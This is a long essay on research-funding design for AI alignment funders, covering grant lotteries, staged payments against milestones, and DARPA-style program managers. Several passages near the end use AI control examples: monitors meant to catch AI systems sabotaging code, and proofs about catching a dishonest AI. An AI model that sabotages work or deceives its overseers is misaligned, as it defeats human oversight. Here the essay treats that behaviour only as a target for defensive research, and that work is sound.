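Goldberg and colleagues proved that if a funder has a complete probability model that it trusts, some choice without randomness will always do at least as well on average as a lottery. A funder that believes the estimates in the example should therefore fund A. Drawing lots is a form of insurance for a funder that doesn't trust its own probability estimates. Manski makes a similar argument for splitting money between an established agenda and a new one.

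### What a draw costs in quality

A lottery lowers the average true value of the funded proposals by an amount that depends on r, the correlation between a proposal's score and its true value. Suppose both follow a bell curve and the fund can afford 20% of its applicants. The top 20% by score average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean in score, so they average 1.40r standard deviations above the mean in true value. If the fund instead draws its winners at random from the top 40%, that average falls to 0.97r. The fund could compromise by accepting the top 10% outright and drawing the other half of its winners from the next 20%.

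| Method | Gain over funding at random | At r = 0.2 | At r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 20% | 1.40r | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Fund the top 10%, draw the rest from the next 20% | 1.31r | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Draw all winners from the top 40% | 0.97r | 0.19 | 0.58 |

The wide draw loses 31% of what the reviewers' scores add, whatever the value of r. That loss is only 0.09 standard deviations when r is 0.2, because the scores add little, and 0.26 when r is 0.6. The narrow draw loses about a fifth as much in both cases.

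To compare these losses with reviewers' time, suppose the example fund gets 80 applications for 16 grants of $625,000, and one standard deviation of quality is worth as much as a grant. Suppose also that without a lottery the fund would ask for five more reviews of every proposal in the band, at five hours each. The wide draw covers 32 proposals, so it saves 800 hours, but it loses research worth about $870,000 if r is 0.2, or $2.6 million if r is 0.6. It is worthwhile only if an hour of a reviewer's time is worth more than about $1,100 at the lower r, or $3,300 at the higher. The narrow draw saves 400 hours, and the thresholds are about $460 and $1,400. A fund might pay $460 for an hour of a scarce specialist's time, but it is unlikely to pay $3,300.

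But the fund could save the same hours, with no loss in expected quality, by accepting the top scorers without further discussion. A lottery therefore helps only if the panel would otherwise insist on arguing, which it may well do. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how to fund research, expects panelists to spend less time on arbitrary distinctions when they can leave them to chance.

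The Research on Research Institute's *What do research funders think about experimenting with grant allocation?* reports that funders were surprised that lotteries don't necessarily save time for applicants or panels. Skipping fine scores entirely could save more time. In Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* (2021), José Luis Ricón proposes that reviewers sort short proposals into those the funder must fund, may fund and shouldn't fund, with a draw among those it may fund.

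### Avin's simulations

A better argument for a lottery is that reviewers' scores may share a bias. If every panel marks down unfamiliar ideas, following the scores more closely makes the problem worse. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin simulated how such a bias would affect a whole field over 50 years.

Avin represents the field as a grid. Each square is a possible project, the square's height is the value of the project's result, and neighboring squares are similar projects. Researchers work on a square for two to seven years. When they finish, they try to move to the best adjacent square and compete for their next grant with newcomers who start in random places. Finished projects lose their remaining value. A major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and raises the value of a cluster of projects elsewhere on the grid.

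Avin compared several ways of choosing whom to fund:

- Peer review: reviewers know the value of any project within two squares of past or present work, and fund the best of these. They reject everything further away.
- Lottery: every candidate has the same chance.
- Triage: half the money goes to the best familiar projects and half to a lottery among unfamiliar ones.
- Perfect foresight: the funder knows the value of every project, which is impossible in reality but useful as a benchmark.

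On grids of 100 by 100 squares or more, the lottery produced more total value than peer review. When discoveries could change the value of other projects, the lottery did about as well as perfect foresight. Its advantage depended on how far reviewers could see, and held at two or three squares. Triage still beat peer review at four or five.

I think most of this comes from one assumption. Avin's simulated reviewers judge familiar projects perfectly and never fund unfamiliar ones, so under peer review researchers can reach most of the grid only by small steps. Avin justifies this assumption with an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which proposals scored much worse when more than 70% of their key terms were new to the literature. That is good evidence that reviewers penalize novelty, but real panels fund some unfamiliar proposals. The simulated researchers are also equally skilled,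 and all of their projects succeed. Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealized model.

These simulations also differ from the lotteries that funders run. Avin's simulated funder draws from all candidates, or from the unfamiliar ones. A partial lottery draws only from proposals that reviewers have approved, which excludes any idea they reject for being strange. A fund convinced by Avin's argument would need something closer to triage. For example, it could set aside two of its 16 grants for proposals that the panel feels unable to judge, screen out those with obvious flaws or possible harms, and draw at random from the rest.

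### What funders have found

New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery among approved applications since 2013, which made a randomized experiment possible. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43), so the uncertainty was wide. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, told HERC, a health economics center at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive but a useful proof of concept. The experiment measured whether winning money helps a researcher and did not test whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel.

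The Austrian evaluation covers five calls, with 1,135 applications and 107 grants. Vingre and colleagues surveyed applicants, interviewed reviewers and compared publication records. Citation results varied more among funded projects than among those in FWF's main program, and 21% of the grantees who responded said that their original approach had failed. Grantees also reported €47.5 million in follow-on funding, compared with €16.3 million in grants. These results reflect the whole program, including its small budgets, anonymous review and open tolerance of failure, so the lottery's contribution can't be separated out.

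One analysis of the lottery itself found that, among applicants in the draw, those with more unusual combinations of disciplines in their past work were more likely to win, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation. Among the other applicants, those with more unusual combinations were slightly less likely to win. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, takes this as a sign that a lottery changes what gets funded. I doubt it shows that. A fair draw can remove a panel's preference for conventional researchers, but it can't give unconventional ones an advantage, so the pattern among the entrants probably reflects luck in a small group or the way the analysis defined the groups. Vingre and colleagues call the results indicative because few applications reached the pool.

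Their results also suggest that the jury could find risky work without a lottery. Of the applicants who won outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46% of those who entered the lottery and 40% of those the reviewers rejected. The first two groups contain only 30 and 39 people, and applicants may overstate how risky their ideas are, but telling reviewers to look for risk seems to have had some effect.

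The clearest change in Britain has been in who applies. The British Academy began drawing lots for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences in 2022. According to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*, applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round, and about 60% of applicants pass the quality threshold. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships and attributed about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch. The share of applicants of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards from 11% to 17%. Both shares rose by six points, so the awards became more diverse mainly because the applicants did, with little effect from the draw itself.

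The UK's Natural Environment Research Council found a small direct effect of the draw in its *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025). The gaps in success rates by sex, ethnicity and disability were smaller under a scheme with a lottery than under the schemes it replaced, but the differences could have been due to chance. Even a draw among all fundable proposals would have done little to close them, because most of the gaps arose when reviewers sorted proposals into bands. After its own trials and simulations, the UK Metascience Unit argued in *A year in metascience (2025)* that the evidence was too weak to call partial randomization a highly effective tool.

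### Objections and replies

Critics say a lottery wastes expert knowledge. Ricón describes an argument by Bedessem (2019) that experts could separate apparently equal projects by considering how each one connects to other research. Ricón replies that the extra comparison costs money and that success is hard to predict. The calculation above suggests that both are right in different cases. A wide draw sacrifices a lot if reviewers are good judges, while a narrow one sacrifices little even then. Valdivia would also keep a separate fund for outstanding proposals, so they never depend on luck.

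Applicants might also write weaker proposals, or submit many poor ones to improve their odds. Surveys have found little evidence of this. Vingre and colleagues cite a survey of New Zealand applicants in which 75% said the lottery hadn't changed how much time they spent and 69% said it hadn't changed their approach. In Austria, few applicants reported any effect, but only 60% of winners and 48% of the others had known about the lottery when they applied. A fund can limit each team to one proposal. It shouldn't mind if applicants spend less time polishing, because by Ricón's figures a grant application takes about 200 hours to write and applicants bear most of the cost of peer review.

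The rise in applications is a more serious problem. If the example fund's applications grew as much as the British Academy's, it would receive about 147 instead of 80. With three five-hour reviews each, the extra applications would add about 1,000 hours of screening, more than the wide draw saves. A fund that wants to explore may still want the extra applicants, particularly if they come from outside its usual network. It could ask for a one-page outline first. The Academy's small grants may also be a poor guide to alignment research, where far fewer people could apply.

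Lotteries can also damage a funder's standing. Ricón cites an Australian agency that declined to try one because it would look as though it didn't know what it was doing. Among Austrian respondents, 81% of winners and 57% of unfunded applicants found the lottery acceptable for 1000 Ideas, but about half of each group thought it raised the risk of funding poor projects. Less than a third of the unfunded applicants answered the survey, so the true level of support may be different. Many respondents accepted a draw only for small, exploratory grants and only after a proper review. In its response to the evaluation, FWF said it would keep the lottery optional, set the criteria for using it in advance and report on its use afterward.

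A private philanthropist doesn't have to justify the draw to taxpayers, but the draw may still put its grantees at a disadvantage. Alignment funders often treat another funder's grant as a sign of quality. A grant won by lot is evidence only that the team passed the screen, so it is less useful when the team applies for its next grant.

The most serious objection for an alignment funder is that some research could do harm. Unlike a failed humanities project, which wastes a small grant, a failed alignment project could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities or publish a method for getting around safeguards. Average review scores hide this risk. If one proposal scores 5, 5 and 5, and another scores 7, 7 and 1 because the third reviewer thinks the work is dangerous, both average 5 and would have the same chance in a lottery.

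A fund should assess harm separately, before the draw, so that scientific merit cannot offset it. It could keep a proposal out of the lottery until someone has resolved every specific concern about harm. This gives each reviewer something close to a veto, which supporters of one agenda could use against a rival. To make that harder, the fund could require the reviewer to write down how the harm would happen and a second specialist to agree that it is plausible.

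### Lotteries and alignment funders

No alignment funder appears to have used a lottery. The two papers by Goldberg and colleagues list public science agencies, academies and a private foundation that use lotteries, but none of them specializes in alignment. Open Philanthropy has paid for related research by co-funding a £5 million program of metascience grants with the UK Metascience Unit.

The UK Alignment Project would have been a natural place to try a lottery, because it funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals. If it had accepted the 40 strongest and drawn the other 20 at random from the next 40, it could have followed 20 funded teams and 20 comparable unfunded ones to see what its money achieved. New Zealand's experience with 88 researchers suggests that a single round of that size would provide very little evidence, though several funders could pool their results.

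A fund that already sets a budget for each agenda can hold a separate draw within each one. Any other fund should cap the number of winners from a single agenda, because a draw can favor one agenda too heavily by chance. For example, if six of the ten proposals in a band are about interpretability and the fund draws four winners from all ten, there is about a 7% chance that all four will be interpretability projects.

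## Paying in stages against milestones

Whether a panel or a lottery picks a proposal, the fund knows little about it on the day of the award. It could know much more in six months if the team spent that time testing the part of the plan most likely to fail. The fund can therefore split the grant into separate payments, called tranches, and tie each later tranche to a milestone, a result that the fund and the team agree on in advance.

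The first tranche then works like a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. The fund gets information about the project and the right to continue funding it, and can stop if the news is bad.

### What the right to stop is worth

If projects cost $3 million each and have a 10% chance of success, a fund that pays for them outright spends an average of $30 million per success. Suppose the fund first gives each team an additional $0.3 million seed grant to run a test. If it then continues every project whatever the test shows, the grants only raise its costs, to $33 million per success.

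The seed saves money once the fund acts on the result. Suppose the test passes 80% of the projects that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. A hundred seeds cost $30 million. Eight of the ten good projects pass, as do 18 of the 90 bad ones, and continuing those 26 costs $78 million. The fund has then spent $108 million on eight successes, or $13.5 million each. Of that $13.5 million, $6.75 million goes to bad projects that passed and $3.75 million goes to seeds.

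If the test is no better than a coin toss, 50 projects pass, five of them good. The total is $180 million, or $36 million per success, which is worse than having no seed at all. Staging beats paying outright only when:

pass rate of good projects − pass rate of bad projects > seed cost / (project cost × chance of failure)

Here the right-hand side is 0.3 / (3 × 0.9), or about 11 percentage points. That is a low bar, though a test that passed 55% of good projects and 45% of bad ones would just miss it.

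A larger seed grant usually pays for a better test, but only up to a point. The pass rates in this table are invented to show the trade-off.

| Seed | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1M | 60% | 40% | $22.7M |
| $0.3M | 80% | 20% | $13.5M |
| $0.6M | 90% | 10% | $12.7M |
| $1.0M | 95% | 5% | $14.9M |

Cost per success does not show how many good projects the test rejects, and those rejections matter more to a funder who needs one agenda to work. If the example fund seeds all 16 of its agendas at $0.3 million each and continues those that pass, it spends about $17 million on average and has a 74% chance of at least one success, assuming the agendas are independent. Paying for six agendas outright would cost $18 million and give a 47% chance. Paying for all 16 outright would cost $48 million, more than the fund has, and raise the chance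 only to 81%.

The fund has to keep money in reserve. About four of the 16 should pass, but there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that seven or more will, and continuing seven costs $21 million.

### Small first grants to energy companies

The best evidence on small first payments comes from the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which 11 US federal agencies pay small companies to develop new technology. A company first competes for an award, worth up to $150,000 in 2013, to prove its concept. Winners can later apply for up to $1 million to develop the technology further.

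Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied applicants to the Department of Energy's program. Officials ranked about 11 companies in each competition without knowing how many awards a separate office would allow, so a company just above the cutoff differed from one just below it mainly by luck. The $150,000 award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% in an earlier version of the study (Howell 2014, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*).

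The officials' rankings did not predict which companies would do well, so investors had little reason to treat an award as a sign of quality. Howell concludes that the money itself mattered, because companies used it to build something investors could examine. Oscilla Power, a wave-energy company, won an award in May 2011 for modeling and prototype tests, and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive credited the proof-of-concept work for the investment.

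The $1 million award did much less than the small one. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, reports that the small award raised a company's citation-weighted patents by about 250% from an average of 12, while the large one doubled them from an average of 20. That is roughly 20 extra citation-weighted patents per $100,000 from the small award and 2 from the large one. The large award had no significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. Too few companies competed for it to allow a comparison around the cutoff, so Howell compared winners with losers. This method tends to overstate an award's effect, since the winners may have been better companies to begin with, but Howell still found little effect.

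Part of the explanation is who applied. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of this research, Howell notes that almost 40% of the companies that won the small award never applied for the large one, and that a disproportionate share of them had raised venture capital. The rules also excluded companies that had changed their business strategy or sold more than half their shares to investors. As a result, the government was choosing among the companies that still needed the large award.

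Howell suggests moving money from the $1 million awards to a larger number of $150,000 ones. That would suit a small alignment fund that leaves scaling up to larger funds, although most alignment teams can't turn to private investors as the energy companies could. Howell compared companies that won money with companies that did not, and none received $1.15 million at once, so the study can't show that staging beats a single large grant.

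### How venture capitalists stage their money

Venture capitalists routinely invest in stages. Azoulay and Li explain that a firm that puts in a small amount first can afford to back a risky idea and abandon it if it shows no promise. Most American life-science laboratories depend on renewable grants, which work similarly because the NIH commits more money only after seeing some results.

The firms also require more agreement as the stakes rise. Azoulay and Li describe a survey of venture firms by Malenko and colleagues (2019), in which one enthusiastic partner could often get an early investment approved, while later investments needed a majority or a consensus. For an alignment fund, this suggests letting one grantmaker approve a seed grant and requiring more people to agree on the $3 million.

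Paying in stages creates what investors call financing risk, the chance that a sound project will run out of money because nobody funds its next stage. A fall in AI share prices could have that effect on alignment projects.

Tian and Wang (2010) found that start-ups were more innovative when their investors were more tolerant of failure, so abandoning failures quickly may not be the most productive habit.

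### The case for tolerating early failure

*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) summarizes a model by the economist Gustavo Manso in which a researcher chooses between a safe project and a risky one that is less likely to succeed. Manso finds that a funder who wants the researcher to choose the risky project has to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. Generous rewards for early success push the researcher toward the safe project.

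A team with a three-year grant might face a review after the first year and lose the last two years of funding if it fails. If a safe idea passes 90% of the time and a bold one 40%, the team can expect 2.8 years of salary from the safe idea and 1.8 from the bold one. A team that wants to keep its staff will therefore propose the safe idea, even if the fund would much prefer the bold one.

The fund may never notice that the quality of its pool has fallen, because its pass rate will look excellent. In the seed example, staging has no advantage over paying outright if it lowers the share of projects that would succeed from 10% to about 4%.

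*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) explains that a funder can best encourage exploration by promising not to stop after a poor start, even when stopping would by then be the sensible choice. Paying in stages is valuable because it lets the fund stop, so a fund can't get the full benefit of both staged payment and Manso's incentive.

In 1980, NIH reviewers liked two of the three projects in the geneticist Mario Capecchi's grant application and advised dropping the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put nearly all the effort into it anyway, and later wrote that the funding would have ended without strong data in time. The data came within four years, and the work earned a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize. A one-year milestone written around the two approved projects would have made that gamble much harder. But we rarely hear about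 researchers who ignored their reviewers and got nowhere, so Capecchi's success doesn't show how often such gambles work.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

Azoulay and colleagues tested the theory by comparing two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organization, appoints scientists for about five years, lets them change direction freely, and gives those it drops two more years of funding while they look for other money. A typical NIH grant lasts three years, pays for a defined project, and ends unless the NIH renews it.

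The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH funding, weighted so that their records before the appointment resembled those of the HHMI group. The HHMI investigators later published 39% more papers than the weighted comparison group, 55% more papers in the top 5% by citations, and 97% more in the top 1%.

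HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment. This is the most persuasive result in the study, because a committee that merely picked better scientists should not have ended up with more flops. HHMI investigators also changed their research topics more than the others did, and NIH panels gave their grant applications worse scores.

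HHMI also pays in stages, but the stages are long and the first review is lenient. Reviewers at that point mostly want to see that the scientist has taken on something new and uncertain. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review, and the number of papers a scientist had published made no difference to who stayed. It ended 28.3% of the remaining appointments at the second review, where publications counted heavily. About 60% of the investigators were still in the program after two reviews.

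The evidence has several weaknesses. HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to branch out. Its funding was also generous, and per dollar its investigators published no more papers than NIH grantees. Azoulay and colleagues can't separate the effect of long appointments from the effects of freedom or detailed feedback from eminent scientists, and such feedback would be hard to provide on a larger scale. They also warn that the results may not hold for less exceptional researchers.

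The larger problem for alignment is time. HHMI investigators began to pull ahead only four or five years after their appointment. If the window for influencing very capable AI has a 90% chance of staying open each year, it has a 59% chance of still being open after five years. If the yearly chance is 70%, that falls to 17%, and if it is 50%, to 3%.

### Choosing the length of a stage

The two sets of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of recipients. Half of HHMI's investigators had already published at least five papers in the top 1% by citations when HHMI appointed them. The energy awards helped young companies most, and each earlier award a company had won reduced a new award's effect on patents by about 20%. A fund could therefore give unfamiliar teams small seed grants with an early test, and give researchers with strong records longer grants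 with a lenient first review.

Long grants may not be enough to make researchers take risks. Carnehl and colleagues cite a survey of American professors by Myers and Tham (2023), in which longer grants encouraged riskier projects only among those with long-term job security. Few people at alignment nonprofits have tenure, so guaranteeing them a period of pay after a grant ends may encourage more risk-taking than adding a year to the initial grant.

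Funders also use staging to make sure that grantees do the work at all, and the threat of withholding money is weaker than it looks. In a model by Maurer and Scotchmer, which Carnehl and colleagues explain, a funder refuses further grants to anyone who took the money and did nothing. A researcher gains by doing the work only if:

λ ≥ r × κ / (v − κ)

Here v is what a grant is worth to the researcher, κ is the cost of doing the work, λ is the chance of having another fundable idea in any later period, and r is the researcher's discount rate. With v at 3, κ at 2 and r at 10%, the threat of losing future grants works if λ is at least 20%. If r is 50%, because the researcher doubts that there will be many more rounds of funding, the threat works only if λ is 100%. Most alignment researchers presumably care about the work itself, but a fund that expects a short window shouldn't count on the prospect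 of future grants to make the others do the work.

### Staff between tranches

A team has to keep paying its researchers, or risk losing them, while a funder decides on the next stage. At the Department of Energy, the first award paid for nine months of work, but the second, of $1 million, arrived about two years after the first. Applying could also occupy one or two employees full-time for two months.

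If a seed team costs $50,000 a month and a fund takes three months to judge the milestone, paying every team's salaries during the wait raises the cost per success from $13.5 million to $15.4 million. If the fund pays nothing during the wait and a third of the teams that pass break up before the money comes, the cost per success also rises to $15.4 million, and the fund gets fewer successes.

A better plan is to set the milestone three months before the seed runs out, so that teams can keep working during the review. Three months is enough, since HHMI completes its reviews in six weeks. The fund could then give the teams it drops three extra months of pay, which brings the cost per success to about $14.9 million. The extra pay makes teams less afraid to report that an idea failed and, by Manso's argument, should also make them more willing to propose ideas that might fail.

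### Who decides whether a team has passed

The grantmaker who championed a seed grant will want to believe that it worked, so somebody else should check the result against the written condition. HHMI uses outside scientists as reviewers and asks each investigator to submit only their five best papers from a period in which the median investigator published 25. The limit keeps reviewers focused on quality and gives investigators no reason to pad the list.

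Funders should inspect research at dates everyone knows. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Ball and Knoepfle (2024) in which a funder pays for each inspection and wants the researcher to keep working toward a breakthrough. The cheapest schedule that keeps the researcher working is to inspect at fixed intervals.

Each tranche also adds a decision, so adding one tranche to each of 16 seed grants means 16 extra reviews. A fund with two grantmakers may prefer to stage only its uncertain grants. Some funders, such as the US energy agency ARPA-E, also let staff renegotiate milestones during a project.

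### Two alignment grants

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is the largest publicly described staged grant in the field. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The two organizations went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks.

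Both conditions concern whether Resolution can use the money, not whether its research is working. The fund's option therefore covers the risk that the group grows too slowly, a real risk for a new organization trying to hire researchers whom AI companies can pay more. It gives Coefficient no set time to review whether the agenda still looks promising. The base is also 68% of the total, compared with 9% for the seed in the earlier example.

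Resolution believes that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, which helps explain the choice, since a team that expects this can't spend a year proving itself on a small grant. Several of its members also had long records, so Coefficient had less to learn from a small first grant. But Coefficient has committed $108 million to one group before seeing what it produces. Resolution hopes to raise money from other funders after it has shown success with partly automated research, which would be an informal milestone judged by those funders.

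By contrast, the program now called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which trains alignment researchers, started small. According to Alexander Berger, whom Hazell quotes, Coefficient's first grant to the program was $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students connected with a Stanford group on existential risk. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains cohorts of around 100 several times a year, accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

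Later funders could see all of this growth before they paid for more of it, so they had the option to continue or stop even though nobody wrote a formal milestone. Berger tells the story because many of Coefficient's best grantees did not look important at the start. A strict test of research output after the first cohort could easily have ended the program. We can't tell from the story how many other $250,000 grants from the same period came to nothing.

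### Writing a good milestone

A good milestone is one that promising projects usually pass and unpromising ones usually fail. "Publish two papers" is a poor milestone because a competent team can publish two papers about almost anything. Azoulay and Li warn that renewing funding based on publication counts can lead scientists to stretch a weak project into a paper, or to search their data for something publishable, when they should accept the failure and move on.

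A milestone should also specify the question and let the team choose the method. NBER describes a study of US Air Force competitions. In some, companies had to propose a narrowly specified product, and in others they could propose anything the Air Force might need. Winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a company's technology, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect.

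For an empirical agenda, the team can often agree on a measurement. For example, a team in AI control might want to build a monitor to catch AI systems sabotaging the code they write. Its seed grant might last six months, with further funding if the monitor catches at least 70% of the sabotage and raises a false alarm on no more than 5% of honest work, on tasks that another group has prepared and the team has never seen. The system doing the sabotage should know how the monitor works, since a real one might.

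The number of tasks matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a monitor worth funding further catches 80% of sabotage in the long run, and a weak one catches 60%. With 20 sabotaged tasks, the good monitor reaches the 70% threshold about 91% of the time and the weak one 25% of the time. With 100 tasks, the figures are 99% and 2%. Preparing 80 more tasks costs very little compared with a $3 million mistake. Even a perfect score would not show whether the monitor works on more capable systems.

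Theoretical agendas rarely have a numerical target, and counting theorems would be as bad as counting papers, especially now that AI systems can help produce them. The team can instead base a milestone on the simplest case in which its central idea might fail. Suppose it hopes to prove that a human who can check only small parts of a long argument can still catch a dishonest AI. The milestone could be to state the claim precisely, then prove or disprove it for arguments made of a single chain of steps, one of which is false. The agreement would say in advance what happens after each outcome.

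| Outcome at nine months | What the fund does |
|---|---|
| The team proves the simple case, and an outside theorist agrees that it captures the difficulty | Pays the next tranche |
| The team finds a counterexample, and a plausible extra assumption removes it | Pays for six more months to study that assumption |
| The team finds a counterexample that defeats the central idea | Ends the project, pays three months of salaries and invites a new proposal |
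| The team has settled nothing | Extends once, by three months, and then stops |

The last row follows a result by Green and Taylor (2016), which Carnehl and colleagues summarize. When a project has an intermediate step that the funder can't verify, the best arrangement has a soft first deadline and a hard second one. For example, a theorist who says a proof is nearly finished may well be right, but the fund can't tell, so it allows only one extension.

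The third row has the most effect on the kind of proposals the fund will receive. A team that disproves its own idea in nine months has saved the fund most of $3 million. If that team loses its funding without notice, the next team will choose a simple case it already knows how to prove.

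## Giving a program manager power to choose and cancel

A written milestone covers only what the fund and the team could foresee. If a rival group solves the problem first, or a new AI model makes the planned experiment pointless, a team can meet its milestone with work that nobody needs. A fund can deal with this by hiring a program manager with the authority to choose, change and end projects. The best-known funder that works this way is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

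### How a DARPA program runs

The Department of Defense set up DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) put the agency's budget at about $3 billion a year and its staff at roughly 100 program managers, or about $30 million a year for each. Managers come from universities, companies or other parts of government and usually stay three to five years.

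A manager starts with a problem, before any team has applied. To get a program approved by the head of their office and DARPA's director, they answer a list of questions named after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s. Put simply, the questions are:

- What are you trying to do, without jargon?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits?
- What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
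- Who will care if it succeeds?
- What are the risks, the cost and the timetable?
- Which tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it is working?

The manager then invites teams to try different approaches to the problem. ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's version of DARPA, ran an early program on batteries for electric cars. In 2010 a typical battery cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour, and the program's target was $250. The program spent $35 million on ten teams from companies, universities and national laboratories.

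An AI control program could work the same way. Suppose a manager has $10 million to find a reliable way of catching AI systems that sabotage the code they write. She gives four teams $1 million each for nine months. One team trains a second model to read the code, another looks for signs of sabotage in the coding model's internal computations, a third studies its written reasoning, and the fourth runs the code in isolation and watches what it does. All four teams then take the same test on tasks they have never seen. At the go/no-go decision, teams that reached the target get another $2 million and the others stop. If only two pass, she has $2 million left for the stronger team or for a fifth approach proposed in the meantime.

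The common test also helps her interpret failure. If all four teams miss the target, the problem is probably harder than she thought, but if only one does, its approach is probably weak. It is much harder for a funder to tell a bad idea from a hard problem when each team has its own grant and milestones.

DARPA gave researchers more discretion in the 1990s, according to Azoulay and colleagues. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, made more use of go/no-go milestones and ended projects that missed them. The share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half in the same period, though Tether was also steering the agency toward work closer to military use. The timing is relevant to an alignment fund that wants theoretical work from universities.

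### How ARPA-E's directors chose projects

DARPA rarely opens its records to researchers, so most of the quantitative evidence comes from ARPA-E, where program managers are called program directors. Outside experts score each full proposal, usually from 1 to 5, on impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Applicants can reply to the reviewers' comments. The program director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

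ARPA-E's program directors are free to ignore the scores that experts give proposals. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses the agency's internal data from 2009 to 2015 to compare the directors' choices with the projects that would have won on scores alone. About half of the funded projects were "promoted", meaning that the director chose them despite low scores. Directors were more likely to choose a proposal if the reviewers disagreed about it, especially if at least one reviewer championed it. They also seemed to prefer proposals that reviewers called "creative".

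The promoted projects did as well on average as the comparison projects on short-term measures, including patents, publications and dealings with the market. The comparison projects had both good scores and the director's approval, so they should have done better if the scores added much to the director's judgment. The study is therefore evidence against letting reviewers veto a director's choice. It doesn't show that the directors were good judges, because nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals they turned down would have done.

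Directors also managed the projects after choosing them. A director who had overruled the reviewers to fund a project may have given it more help, in which case the results reflect good management as much as good selection.

Wang calls ARPA-E's system the closest existing analog to a golden ticket, and found that rejected papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than a random draw. The two findings are compatible because Wang's rule used only the scores, while an ARPA-E director could read the reviewers' reasons and the applicant's reply, and then had to work with the team for years.

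Neither study settles whether managers' discretion leads to more breakthroughs, which is the main argument for it. Azoulay and colleagues point out that agencies like these aim for results so rare that nobody can measure their frequency in time to inform funding decisions. As of 2018, ARPA-E had not yet had a success on the scale of DARPA's.

### What directors changed after the award

ARPA-E reviews each project's milestones and work plan every quarter, according to ExecutiveGov, and Physics Today reports that a program director can quickly end a project that isn't progressing. In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal data to examine how directors used these powers. Directors could abandon a project, or cut or extend its budget or timeline. They made changes frequently, most often to timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong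 performance.

Projects that directors had cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. For example, a three-year project that a director shortened to two years would tend to produce less than an ordinary two-year project. Directors may have correctly identified weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have done damage, because a team that planned for three years has to abandon experiments halfway and may lose staff. If the damage is large, a fund has another reason to make cuts only on dates that the team knows in advance.

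The directors responded more strongly to poor performance than to good performance, which suggests that they used their powers mainly to limit losses. The money they saved would do more good if they moved it to projects that were going well, as a bandit rule would recommend. A manager probably finds it easier to justify cutting a budget after a missed milestone than doubling one because a team is ahead of schedule.

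Much of this evidence comes from a few people. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) concluded that the agency benefits from giving its directors authority and actively managing projects. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the committee that wrote it, and Goldstein and Kearney were the committee's consultants. Kearney invests for a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded. In 2018, none of the four knew of another quantitative study that used an ARPA agency's internal program data.

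### Whether alignment research suits the model

Azoulay and colleagues argue that the model suits research with a definite mission on an early-stage technology, in a field where the usual sources of money and ideas work badly.

Alignment research has a mission, but a program manager also needs targets that a team can clearly hit or miss. AI control has some, such as having a monitor catch a set share of sabotage. So does formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Interpretability has fewer, though teams could compete to predict how a model will behave in situations that the judges keep secret. Theoretical alignment has hardly any. Theorists with different ideas about how trained systems behave usually aren't trying to prove the same thing, so a manager has no common test for choosing between them.

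Azoulay and colleagues describe the early stage of a technology as the start of an S-curve, in which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly once the basic method works, and finally levels off. Most alignment agendas are surely near the start. But the AI systems they study keep changing, so a monitor that has improved steadily against this year's models may fail against next year's. A manager with a three-year term could see the program return to the bottom of the curve more than once.

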